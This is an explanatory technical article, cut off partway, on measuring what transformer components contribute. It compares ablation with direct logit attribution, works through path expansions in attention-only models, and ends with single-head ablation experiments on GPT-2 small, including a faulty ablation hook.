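# Ablation in transformers: measuring what a component contributes, and where linear attribution fails

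## How a transformer adds up its components' outputs, and what it means to remove one

Ablation is a way to find out what one part of a trained neural network does. A researcher removes the part, or replaces its output with a neutral value, then runs the network again and measures how the result changes. Neuroscientists similarly infer what a brain region does from the effects of lesions.

Nearly every part of a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, adds a vector to a shared running sum, and the model computes its output from that sum. One can therefore calculate how far a single term pushes the output towards a given answer without rerunning the model. This method, called linear attribution, takes very little compute, but its results differ from those of ablation, often by a lot. Explaining the difference requires some background on how a transformer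 builds its sum, and exact definitions of what each method measures.

### From tokens to a running sum

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It first looks up a vector for each input token, called the token's embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, each embedding has 768 entries.

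The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An attention layer moves information between token positions. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither kind of layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. If $z^{l}$ is the vector at some position after layer $l$, and $a^{l}$ and $m^{l}$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP parts, then

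$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Unrolling the recursion gives the final stream $r$ as the embedding $e$ plus everything that any layer added at that position:

$$r = e + \sum_{l} \left(a^{l} + m^{l}\right).$$

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" to mean anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a whole layer, an attention head or an MLP neuron. The vector a component adds on a given input is called its write.

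The model normalises the final stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. This produces a score for each token, called a logit. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little on its own. Many experiments therefore measure a logit difference, the logit of one answer token minus that of a rival. This difference equals the log-odds between the two tokens when all others are excluded.

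### Why each attention head has its own write

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. For each position $i$, a head computes weights $A_{ij}$ over the current and earlier positions $j$. It multiplies each position's vector $x_j$ by a value matrix $W_V$ and takes the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$, which is the head's result vector. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 heads, and each result vector has 64 entries.

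The usual textbook formula then joins the 12 result vectors end to end into one vector of 768 entries and multiplies it by a single output matrix $W_O$. Written like that, the layer seems to blend its heads, and one might doubt that any head has an output of its own. But matrix multiplication is linear. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one can cut $W_O$ into blocks of columns, one block per head, and get

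$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^{h} r^{h}.$$

Here $r^h$ is the result vector of head $h$. Its write is $W_O^h r^h$, a full-length vector in the residual stream, and the layer's output is exactly the sum of its heads' writes. Nothing in this step is approximate. The joined version survives because it is one large multiplication, which computers do faster. An MLP layer splits in the same way: its write is the sum, over neurons, of each neuron's activation times that neuron's column of the second matrix. (A bias vector, where a layer has one, belongs to no particular head or neuron.)

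*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short undated note by a researcher at Columbia University, argues that this additivity is less useful than people sometimes suppose. The final stream is linear in the writes, but each write depends nonlinearly on earlier ones. Changing what layer 5 adds also changes the inputs to layers 6, 7 and 8, so their writes change too. The new sum therefore differs from the old one in more than layer 5's term.

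### Normalisation, the step that does not add

A modern transformer normalises the stream every time a component reads from it, and once more before the unembedding. There are two common recipes. LayerNorm takes a vector $z$ with $d$ entries and computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} + \beta, \qquad \mu(z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} z_i, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i}\left(z_i - \mu(z)\right)^2},$$

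where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced as a cheaper alternative, drops the mean and the bias:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} z_i^2}.$$

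Most of LayerNorm doesn't interfere with additivity. Multiplying by $\gamma$ is a fixed linear map and adding $\beta$ is a fixed shift. The next layer begins with a matrix multiplication, so one can absorb both into that matrix and its bias. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the algebra. Subtracting the mean is also linear, because it is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix $I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones.

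The centring can also be done earlier, in a layer's output matrix. If each column of that matrix sums to zero, the layer's output has zero mean on every input, so LayerNorm has no mean to subtract from it. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) uses this to convert a transformer with LayerNorm into one with RMSNorm that computes exactly the same function, provided the original normalises before each layer, as current models do. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to other architectures and gives an algorithm for detecting where it applies.

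The division by $\sigma(z)$ remains. The normalisation scale $\sigma$ is proportional to the length of the stream vector (the centred vector, for LayerNorm). No fixed matrix can absorb the division, because $\sigma$ changes from input to input and depends on all the writes at once. Elhage and colleagues contrast this with batch normalisation, an older technique that divides by constants after training and so can be folded completely into the weights.

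After all the folding, the logit of a token $y$ takes a simple form. Write $u_y$ for the token's output direction, meaning its row of $W_U$ with the gain $\gamma$ and the centring absorbed, write $c_i$ for the writes (counting the embedding as one of them), and let $b_y$ be a constant. Then

$$\mathrm{logit}_y = \frac{u_y \cdot r}{\sigma(r)} + b_y = \frac{1}{\sigma(r)} \sum_i u_y \cdot c_i + b_y.$$

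The numerator is a sum with one term per component. All the terms share a denominator, which depends on every component.

### Ablation as an intervention

Statisticians describe cause and effect with structural causal models. Such a model is a graph in which a function computes each variable from its parents, except for some outside variables whose values are random. An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$, replaces the function for $Z$ with the constant $z'$. Everything downstream of $Z$ is then recomputed from the new value, while everything upstream stays the same.

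McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observe that a neural network is already a causal model. The prompt $x$ sets the outside variables, the activations and logits are the remaining variables, and the network's connections form the graph. Ablating a component $C$ that normally writes $c$ means running the network under $\mathrm{do}(C = \tilde c)$ for some replacement $\tilde c$ and letting all later layers recompute. Experimenters know the network's whole graph, including every parameter, and can run the same prompt with and without the ablation as often as they like. In medicine, researchers have to guess the causal graph and can't both treat and not treat the same patient at the same time.

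Three choices for $\tilde c$ are common. Zero ablation uses the zero vector, mean ablation uses the component's average write over a reference dataset, and resample ablation uses the component's write on some other input. Researchers usually average the effects of resample ablation over many such inputs, which differs from inserting the average write once.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero is not a special value for the rest of the network, which was never trained with that component's output set to zero. Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every reference sentence is in English, neither method deletes the information that the text is English. Later cases show how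 much the choice of ablation can matter. Resample ablation is also called activation patching, interchange intervention or causal tracing, though some authors give these terms narrower meanings.

Researchers were ablating attention heads before anyone described transformers in terms of a residual stream. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) gave each head a mask variable, set to 1 to keep its output and 0 to delete it. One of their two models translated English into French. Its encoder, which processes the English sentence, had 96 self-attention heads in six layers of 16. When they deleted these heads one at a time, only eight of the deletions made a statistically significant difference to the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, and four of those eight raised it. Most of the 144 heads in BERT, a Google text-analysis model, were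 just as dispensable individually. When they deleted many heads together, they could remove up to about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that.

Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". The words "given the rest of the model" matter because removing a head may barely change the score either when the head writes nothing useful or when other heads can do the same useful work. Kadem and Zheng's (2026) historical review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treats these experiments as part of a turn away from inspecting attention weights, since several studies had found that heavy attention to a token was poor evidence that the token mattered to the prediction. Ablation gives causal evidence where the weights give only a correlation,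 but that evidence is about how the whole network responds to losing a head, rather than about the head alone.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal inference divides such a response into direct and indirect effects. In an example that Pearl (2013) borrows from the philosophical literature in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. The pill's total effect on thrombosis combines the harmful direct effect with the protective indirect one, and could be zero even if the pill itself were dangerous.

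For a transformer, let $c$ be a component's original write and $\tilde c$ its replacement. Let $m$ stand for the original writes of all the later components, and $\tilde m$ for the writes they produce after the replacement. Let $Y$ be the output of interest, a logit or a logit difference, computed from these writes with the final normalisation included. The total effect is what ordinary ablation measures:

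$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(\tilde c, \tilde m) - Y(c, m).$$

The direct effect replaces the write while holding every later write at its original value, so that the change can reach the output only through the final stream:

$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(\tilde c, m) - Y(c, m).$$

The indirect effect leaves the component's own write alone and gives the later components the writes that they would have produced had it been replaced:

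$$\mathrm{IE} = Y(c, \tilde m) - Y(c, m).$$

Pearl showed how to define the indirect effect, the part of a treatment's effect that passes through intermediate variables. Holding those variables fixed isolates the direct path, but no variable can be held fixed to block the direct path and leave the others open. Pearl instead proposed withholding the treatment and setting the intermediate variables to the values they would have had under it. This is only a thought experiment with patients, but it can be done in a network with an extra run.

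Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. In general

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{DE} + \mathrm{IE} + \mathrm{INT},$$

where INT is an interaction term: the amount by which changing both things at once differs from the sum of changing each alone. One can hide the term by measuring one of the two effects from a different starting point, and *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) writes out both ways of doing so. In the transformer as set up here, the interaction has a single source. The final stream is a sum, so $c$ and $m$ contribute to it independently, and only the last division couples them. Hold that division fixed, and direct and indirect effects sum to the total exactly.

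Much of the literature on activation patching treats the change of prompt as the cause and the component as a mediator. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows this convention and defines a component's "natural indirect effect" by comparing the ordinary run with a run in which the component's output comes from another prompt. That replacement is a resample ablation, and the natural indirect effect is the same, apart from the sign, as the component's total effect defined above.

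### Direct logit attribution

The formula for the logit suggests a measure that needs no intervention at all. Take a component's term in the sum, with the scale that the model actually used on that input:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_y(c) = \frac{u_y \cdot c}{\sigma(r)}.$$

This is direct logit attribution. For a logit difference, the difference between the two tokens' output directions takes the place of $u_y$. Since $\sigma(r)$ is now a fixed number, the attributions of all components, plus the constant, add up exactly to the logit. If later writes and the scale are all frozen, replacing $c$ with $\tilde c$ changes the logit by $\mathrm{DLA}_y(\tilde c) - \mathrm{DLA}_y(c)$, which for zero ablation is minus the attribution. For this reason, McGrath and colleagues treat attribution as a measurement of the direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda call it the "direct effect". The definition of DE above differs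 only in letting the final scale change.

*Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer that plans a route from node to node and can output an abort token when the route so far is invalid. On a set of invalid routes, the abort logit averaged 29.0, with the MLP layer contributing +29.6 and everything before it −0.68. Changing the previous node to make the last step valid reduced the MLP layer's contribution to +1.5, while the rest moved only to −1.15. So the MLP layer writes the abort signal. This is about as favourable a setting for attribution as one could find, because only the normalisation comes after the MLP layer.

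A component's attribution can differ from the effect of ablating it when even one other component is downstream. In an invented model, the stream has four entries, and the first entry after RMSNorm is the answer's logit. The embedding is $(1, 4, 0, 0)$, a head writes $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, and a later MLP layer writes nothing when the head's write is present. The final stream is $(3, 4, 0, 0)$, its RMSNorm scale is 2.5, and the answer's logit is $3/2.5 = 1.2$. The head's attribution is $2/2.5 = 0.8$, two thirds of the total. The MLP layer writes $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ whenever the head's write is missing, as it is when the head is zero-ablated.

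| Change in the logit from 1.2 | Scale recomputed | Scale frozen at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect (MLP write held at zero) | −0.715 | −0.8 |
| Indirect effect (head kept, MLP writes 1) | +0.214 | +0.4 |
| Interaction | +0.195 | 0 |
| Total effect (ordinary ablation) | −0.306 | −0.4 |

The head's attribution is 0.8, but ablating it lowers the output by 0.306. Both numbers are correct. They differ partly because the MLP layer compensates for the missing head, and partly because removing the head shortens the residual stream, so dividing by the stream's length magnifies what is left.

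Conversely, ablating a head may make the answer wrong even though the head has no attribution for the final prediction. This can happen when the head writes at an early token position, because its output can reach the final position's sum only through a later attention head.

Direct logit attribution measures how much a component's output contributes directly to the answer on one input, using a single ordinary run. Finding out what the model would output without that component is a separate question that requires an ablation. The result depends on what replaces the component's output and on how the change affects every later component.

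In practice researchers often use attribution to decide what to ablate. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, studied how the balance between two repeated symbols in a prompt shifts the preference of Pythia-410M, an open model with 384 heads, between two answer words. They ranked the heads by attribution, kept 192, cut those to 48 by intervening on each one, and then searched for small sets that worked jointly. Deleting the chosen sets, of between 1 and 12 heads, removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the shift, depending on how the symbols were ordered. Their theory relates the two measures through

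$$y^{\mathrm{abl}} = y - \sum_{i} s_i + \xi,$$

where $y$ is the logit difference, $s_i$ is the dot product of head $i$'s write with the answer direction, the sum runs over the ablated heads, and $\xi$ is whatever makes the equation true. The equation holds by definition. That $\xi$ is small is an extra assumption, and Li and colleagues are explicit that the additivity of the residual stream does not supply it.

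## Attention-only models, where the output splits exactly into separate paths

For one family of small transformers, we can write out the leftover quantity $\xi$ in Li and colleagues' equation in full, without making assumptions about it. Elhage and colleagues trained models with no MLP layers and zero, one or two attention layers, typically with 12 heads per layer. If we fix the attention weights at their values for a given input, the logits of such a model are a sum of matrix products, each corresponding to one path from an input token to the output.

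Leaving out the MLP layers is a drastic simplification, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Leaving out biases matters much less. A head's attention weights sum to one, so a constant added to every value vector passes through the weighted sum unchanged and becomes a constant in the logits. Biases on queries and keys affect only where a head attends. Position also affects only where a head attends, because these models add position vectors only when computing queries and keys, not to the residual stream. GPT-2 adds them to the embeddings, which would create further paths. The models use LayerNorm, but the derivation ignores it at first.

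### One layer

Let $t_i$ be the vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, so the token's embedding is $x_i = W_E t_i$. A model with no layers multiplies this by the unembedding $W_U$ to get the logits $W_U W_E t_i$. These logits depend only on the current token, so at best the model can learn which tokens tend to follow each token.

A head $h$ adds $\sum_j A^h_{ij} W^h_{OV} x_j$ to the stream, where $W^h_{OV} = W^h_O W^h_V$ combines its value and output matrices. With one layer of heads, the logits at position $i$ are therefore

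$$W_U W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j.$$

The first term is the direct path, which still handles pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" that follow no general rule of grammar. In each head's term, the matrix $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives how much attending to one token changes the logit of another, and the attention weight $A^h_{ij}$ scales this effect.

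This separation limits what a head can learn. Its attention weight depends on the earlier token and the current one, while its effect on the output depends on the earlier token and the predicted token. If a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their one-layer models.

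The formula looks linear in the tokens, but the attention weights are themselves functions of the tokens:

$$A^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top} W^h_{QK}\, x_j\right),$$

where $W^h_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. To get around this, one can run the model once and save the attention weights, then run it again with the saved weights forced on every head. The second run gives the same output as the first, but the logits are now a linear function of the tokens. This is what freezing the attention patterns means.

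### Two layers

Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the heads of the first and second layers. The stream after the first layer is

$$x^1_j = x_j + \sum_{h \in H_1} \sum_k A^h_{jk} W^h_{OV}\, x_k,$$

and the second layer does the same thing to $x^1$:

$$x^2_i = x^1_i + \sum_{g \in H_2} \sum_j A^g_{ij} W^g_{OV}\, x^1_j.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second and multiplying by $W_U$ gives the logits:

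$$W_U x_i \;+ \sum_{h \in H_1 \cup H_2} \sum_j A^h_{ij} W_U W^h_{OV} x_j \;+ \sum_{g \in H_2} \sum_{h \in H_1} \sum_k \left(A^g A^h\right)_{ik} W_U W^g_{OV} W^h_{OV}\, x_k.$$

The substitution splits what a second-layer head reads into the embedding plus one part per first-layer head, and treats each part separately. This works only if the attention weights $A^g$ are fixed and there is no MLP or normalisation in between. If the weights could vary, changing one part of $x^1$ would change the weight on all the others. An MLP would apply a nonlinear function to $x^1$, and a nonlinear function of a sum isn't the sum of the function's values. Normalisation would divide every part by a number that depends on all of them.

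Each pair term acts like a separate attention head, with the attention pattern $A^g A^h$ and the combined matrix $W^g_{OV} W^h_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already serve that purpose.

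With 12 heads per layer, there are $1 + 24 + 144 = 169$ terms. Each further layer multiplies the count by 13, so a 12-layer model would have about 23 trillion terms.

### Removing a head removes every path through it

A head's write is different from a path, and this matters for ablation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reduces the two-layer expansion to its simplest case, with one head per layer and each head a matrix. We can replace the matrices with numbers. If the embedding is 1, the first head multiplies its input by 2, and the second multiplies its input by 3, then the output is $(1+2)(1+3) = 12$, which expands into four paths worth 1, 2, 3 and 6.

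| Removed | Output | Drop | Direct logit attribution of what was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | – | – |
| First head | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Second head | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Both heads | 1 | 11 | 11 |

The first head writes 2, so its direct logit attribution is 2. The second head reads that 2 and turns it into 6 more, so ablating the first head removes 8. The second head writes 9 in total, including the 6. Its attribution and ablation effect agree because no later head reads its output. For the first head, $\xi$ is exactly $-6$, the negative of the contribution from the path through both heads. The drops from ablating each head separately add up to 17, more than the 11 lost by removing both, because each single ablation removes the path through both heads and so its 6 is counted twice.

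So the two methods can disagree even in a model with no nonlinearity left in it. In the full two-layer model with frozen patterns, removing a first-layer head that writes $c_j$ at each position $j$ lowers the logits at position $i$ by

$$W_U \left( c_i + \sum_{g \in H_2} \sum_j A^g_{ij} W^g_{OV}\, c_j \right).$$

The first part is the head's direct logit attribution. The rest is everything that second-layer heads pass on from it.

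### Measuring the loss one order at a time

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether the pair terms mattered in their two-layer model. No single pair looked important, but 144 small terms could still add up to a large effect. A pair term is not a separate activation that can be set to zero, and computing every path separately would be very slow in a deeper model. They instead found a way to ablate all terms of a given order together, where a term's order is the number of heads on its path.

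1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Every head now reads the bare embeddings, and the loss is that of the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the patterns forced. This time add the outputs saved in step 2, and save the new outputs as they come. The loss now reflects the direct path and all the single-head terms.
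4. Repeat with the outputs saved in step 3. The second-layer heads computed these while reading the first layer's writes, so they include the pair terms. In a two-layer model this run restores the ordinary output.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal contribution of paths of that order. Each additional layer requires only one more run, even though it multiplies the number of paths.

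The pair terms made only a small difference to the loss. Most of the improvement over the direct path came from the single-head terms, especially those for the second layer's heads. Elhage and colleagues concluded that analysis of this model could focus on the direct path and individual heads, but warned that virtual heads might matter more in larger models.

These marginal figures depend on the order in which the terms are added, because the logits are a sum of the terms but the loss is a nonlinear function of the logits. If the single-head terms have already made the right token nearly certain, a pair term that also favours it can't lower the loss much further.

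### What frozen patterns leave out

Both layers of the two-layer model are essential to induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before, so it would be wrong to infer from this experiment that the first layer does little. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) illustrates induction with a song lyric in which "I missed you so bad" comes just before a second "I missed you so". The paper's model predicts "much" after the first "so" and, correctly, "bad" after the second.

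This takes two heads. A previous-token head in the first layer writes, at every position, a record of the token just before it. At the second "so", an induction head in the second layer attends to a position whose record matches "so". The token at that position is "bad", and the head raises the logit of "bad". Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about which words go together don't help.

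The first head affects the second through the attention score, which for a second-layer head $g$ is

$$\left(x^1_i\right)^{\top} W^g_{QK}\, x^1_j.$$

A first-layer head's output can change where a later head attends or what it copies. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition when the output changes the later head's query, K-composition when it changes the key, and V-composition when it changes the value. Only V-composition produces the pair terms in the logits. Induction depends on K-composition, which doesn't appear when the attention patterns are frozen.

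A made-up example shows how much of a head's effect freezing the attention patterns can hide. Suppose an induction head can attend to ten positions, and the previous-token head's output raises the score of the right one by $\ln 81 \approx 4.4$ while the other nine stay at zero. The softmax gives the right position a weight of $81/(81+9) = 0.9$. If full attention there adds 10 to the correct token's logit, the induction head contributes 9. Without the previous-token head, all ten scores are equal, so the weight falls to 0.1 and the contribution to 1. Ordinary ablation of the previous-token head therefore lowers the logit by 8. With frozen patterns, the same ablation leaves the logit unchanged, because the induction head keeps the 0.9 weight that depended on the previous-token head's output.

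Frozen-pattern ablation thus measures how the output depends on the information heads carry, given where they attend. It does not measure how each head came to attend there, and Elhage and colleagues stress that their loss measurements do not measure the effects of Q- or K-composition.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" estimated composition separately by multiplying the two heads' weight matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. At first, K-composition with a single previous-token head seemed to be the only significant kind in the model, but the code turned out to have a bug. The corrected diagram shows more composition, including two induction heads that also rely on a head attending to the last several tokens.

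Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the simple account of induction by intervening on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer and two induction heads in total. Their method, path patching, duplicates shared parts of the computation until every path has its own copy of the input. The experimenter gives the original text to the paths that are important under a hypothesis and an unrelated text to the others. For the value input to the induction heads, for instance, they kept the token at each position and replaced everything that first-layer heads had added. A hypothesis scores 100% if the restricted model has the same loss as the original on every token, and 0% if its loss is as far off as when all paths through the induction heads carry unrelated text.

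| Input to the induction heads | What stayed intact | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The token itself | 64.1% |
| Query | The token itself | 48.7% |
| Key | The previous-token head's output | 53.3% |
| All three | As above | 28.2% |

The simple account captures a little over a quarter of what these two heads do. The first row tests V-composition, which accounts for over a third of the effect. Elhage and colleagues found only a small contribution from pair terms, but the two experiments measured different things in different models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored the absolute change in loss on each token, so that increases and decreases couldn't cancel, and took it as a share of the induction heads' effect instead of the whole model's performance. Their replacement text could also do damage of its own, whereas the order-by-order procedure only leaves terms out.

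Path patching doesn't require frozen attention patterns or linearity, and it also works with MLP layers. It can measure what happens in a nonlinear network when a particular path carries different information, but the effects measured for separate paths need not add up to the output. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The residual expansion* argued that expanding a transformer's output into a sum over all its paths fails as soon as a component on the path is nonlinear.

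### Putting MLP layers and normalisation back

In a one-layer model with an MLP, most of the expansion still holds. With frozen attention, the input to each neuron's activation function is a sum of paths from the tokens, and the function's output affects the logits linearly. Only the activation function itself, GeLU in many models, prevents the model's output from splitting exactly into separate paths. The problem grows in deeper models, because later MLP layers apply further nonlinear functions to the outputs of earlier ones.

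In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model with an MLP but no normalisation or biases. Its logits are the exact sum of a direct path, an attention path and an MLP path. Even an exact decomposition like this can be hard to interpret. When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", it correctly predicts the final "E", but none of the three paths has "E" as its top token. The direct path favours " Mrs", the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". "E" has the highest total score because all three paths score it fairly high.

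To trace connections through the MLP, they replaced it with a transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the layer's output from more interpretable units. The transcoder doesn't match that output exactly, so the expansion gains an error term. The expansion has about 331 million weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. A weight's size is a poor guide to how useful it is. For example, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this connection affects the output it makes the prediction worse. Removing the 70% of weights with the least estimated effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

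One can also freeze the MLP by holding each neuron's activation at its original value, just as one holds attention weights. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) do this in *Every Component Is a Lookup* and trace credit for a prediction back through the resulting linear graph. They compared scores for how strongly a component's output acts on later components with the damage from removing that output from those components' inputs. Within each layer, the rank correlations were between 0.72 and 0.96 in Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the scores rank components in roughly the right order, but a rank correlation can't show that the amounts match. In GPT-2 small, first-layer components received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task under study, so Chen and colleagues distinguish a component's contribution from its causal effect.

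Normalisation does less harm to the expansion. Dividing by a number commutes with multiplying by a matrix, so on any one input the output still splits into the same paths, but with different weights. The direct path is divided once, by the final normalisation scale, while a path through two heads is divided three times, once before each head and once at the end. Elhage and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to compare the importance of paths that pass through different layers. In their models, the first layer's scale depends only on the token, so it can be computed in advance for the whole vocabulary. Later scales depend on what earlier heads add to the residual stream, so ablating those heads changes them.

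### When removing a write subtracts its term

Setting a head's write to zero lowers a logit by exactly that write's term under five conditions.

1. Every later head keeps its original attention weights. Softmax attention breaks this condition in a full transformer, because the write helps to form later queries and keys, and each weight depends on the scores of all the positions.
2. Every later MLP layer responds linearly to the change. The activation function breaks this. With ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones alone, the condition holds as long as the ablation doesn't push any neuron across zero. GeLU is curved, so there it holds only approximately.
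3. Every normalisation between the write and the output divides by the same number as before. LayerNorm and RMSNorm break this, and because one of them sits just before the unembedding, it can fail even for a component in the last layer.
4. The term includes every path from the write to the output. Direct logit attribution counts only the path straight to the unembedding, so it falls short whenever later heads or MLP layers pass the write on. For several heads removed together, each path through more than one of them must count only once.
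5. The output is a logit or a logit difference. The final softmax breaks the equality for probabilities and for the loss, even if the first four conditions hold.

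## Removing one head from GPT-2 small: where to intervene, what to measure, what to compare with

Any calculation of an ablation's expected effect assumes that the code removes the right vector. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating heads and found that it never removed a head. The program ran without errors and changed the model's predictions every time, so nothing looked wrong. Huang repaired it and used it on GPT-2 small to test how much one can learn by ablating single heads.

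### Zeroing the right vector

Researchers usually ablate with a hook. *The Hook System*, from the documentation for the interpretability library TransformerLens, describes hooks as a way to read, change or replace an activation as the model runs, without editing the model's code.

An attention layer in GPT-2 small outputs 768 numbers and has 12 heads, so it is tempting to think that 64 of those numbers belong to each head. The faulty program zeroed the first 64 to remove the first head, the next 64 to remove the second, and so on. The numbers do divide up like this before the layer multiplies them by its output matrix $W_O$. After that step, each head's write spreads over all 768 entries. Let $P_h$ be the matrix that keeps the $h$-th slice of 64 entries and zeroes the rest. Ignoring the bias, the two methods subtract different vectors from the layer's output:

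$$\text{correct: } W_O^h r^h \qquad\qquad \text{faulty: } P_h \sum_g W_O^g r^g.$$

The faulty method deletes only a twelfth of the entries in the intended head's write, and it deletes the same entries from every other head's write. For example, suppose two heads write $(3, 3)$ and $(1, -1)$ into a stream with two entries, for a total of $(4, 2)$. Removing the first head should leave $(1, -1)$. Zeroing the first entry instead leaves $(0, 2)$, which still contains part of both writes.

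Moving the hook to the input of $W_O$ and zeroing $r^h$ there fixes the problem, because the head's contribution to the residual stream is then exactly zero. The "full ablation" in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) zeroes the same vector. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) gets the same result with the kind of mask Michel and colleagues used.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task, a minimal version of induction. The prompt lists four random common words, then repeats the first three, and the model should continue with the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads with each method and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. The correlation between the two methods' results was 0.057, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads, the correlation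 was 0.001, and the top five again had no heads in common.

A ranking of heads made with the faulty hook is therefore close to worthless. Huang found the error in one program, so we don't know how often it occurs in published work. It is easy to test for, and Huang's code does so by checking that the hook zeroes the requested slice of $W_O$'s input and nothing else, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

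### Accuracy, log-probability and raw logits

Huang also tested GPT-2 small on 200 additions of numbers from 1 to 20. The model got none right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task its accuracy was 99.5%, which an ablation could lower only if it made the model rank another word above the correct one.

The log-probability of the right answer can change in both cases. On arithmetic it averaged −7.44 nats, a probability of about 1 in 1,700, and could still go lower. On copying it averaged −0.83 nats, a probability of about 0.44. Ablating one of the heads that Huang later singled out lowered it by 0.41 nats on average, which would reduce that probability to 0.29. A word with a probability of 0.29 may well remain the model's first choice, in which case accuracy does not change even though the probability has fallen by a third.

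The raw logit of the correct token also moves freely, but it can mislead. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) removed nine heads together from Pythia 1B on ordinary text. The correct token's logit fell by 3.00, but the loss rose by only 0.05 nats. Xu takes the gap as a sign that later layers rebuilt most of the output. A simpler reading is that the logits of the leading rivals fell about as much as the correct token's. The loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the correct token's logit, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95 for the loss to rise by just 0.05. The drop of 3.00 is therefore weak evidence by itself that these heads matter. The fall in accuracy, from 27.9% to 21.1%, is better evidence.

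### Comparing with other heads

If one ablates 144 heads and picks the five with the largest effects, some of them may be there by luck. To guard against this, Huang split the 200 copying examples in half before measuring anything, chose the heads on one half, and evaluated them on the other. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves correlated at 0.974, so luck played a small part.

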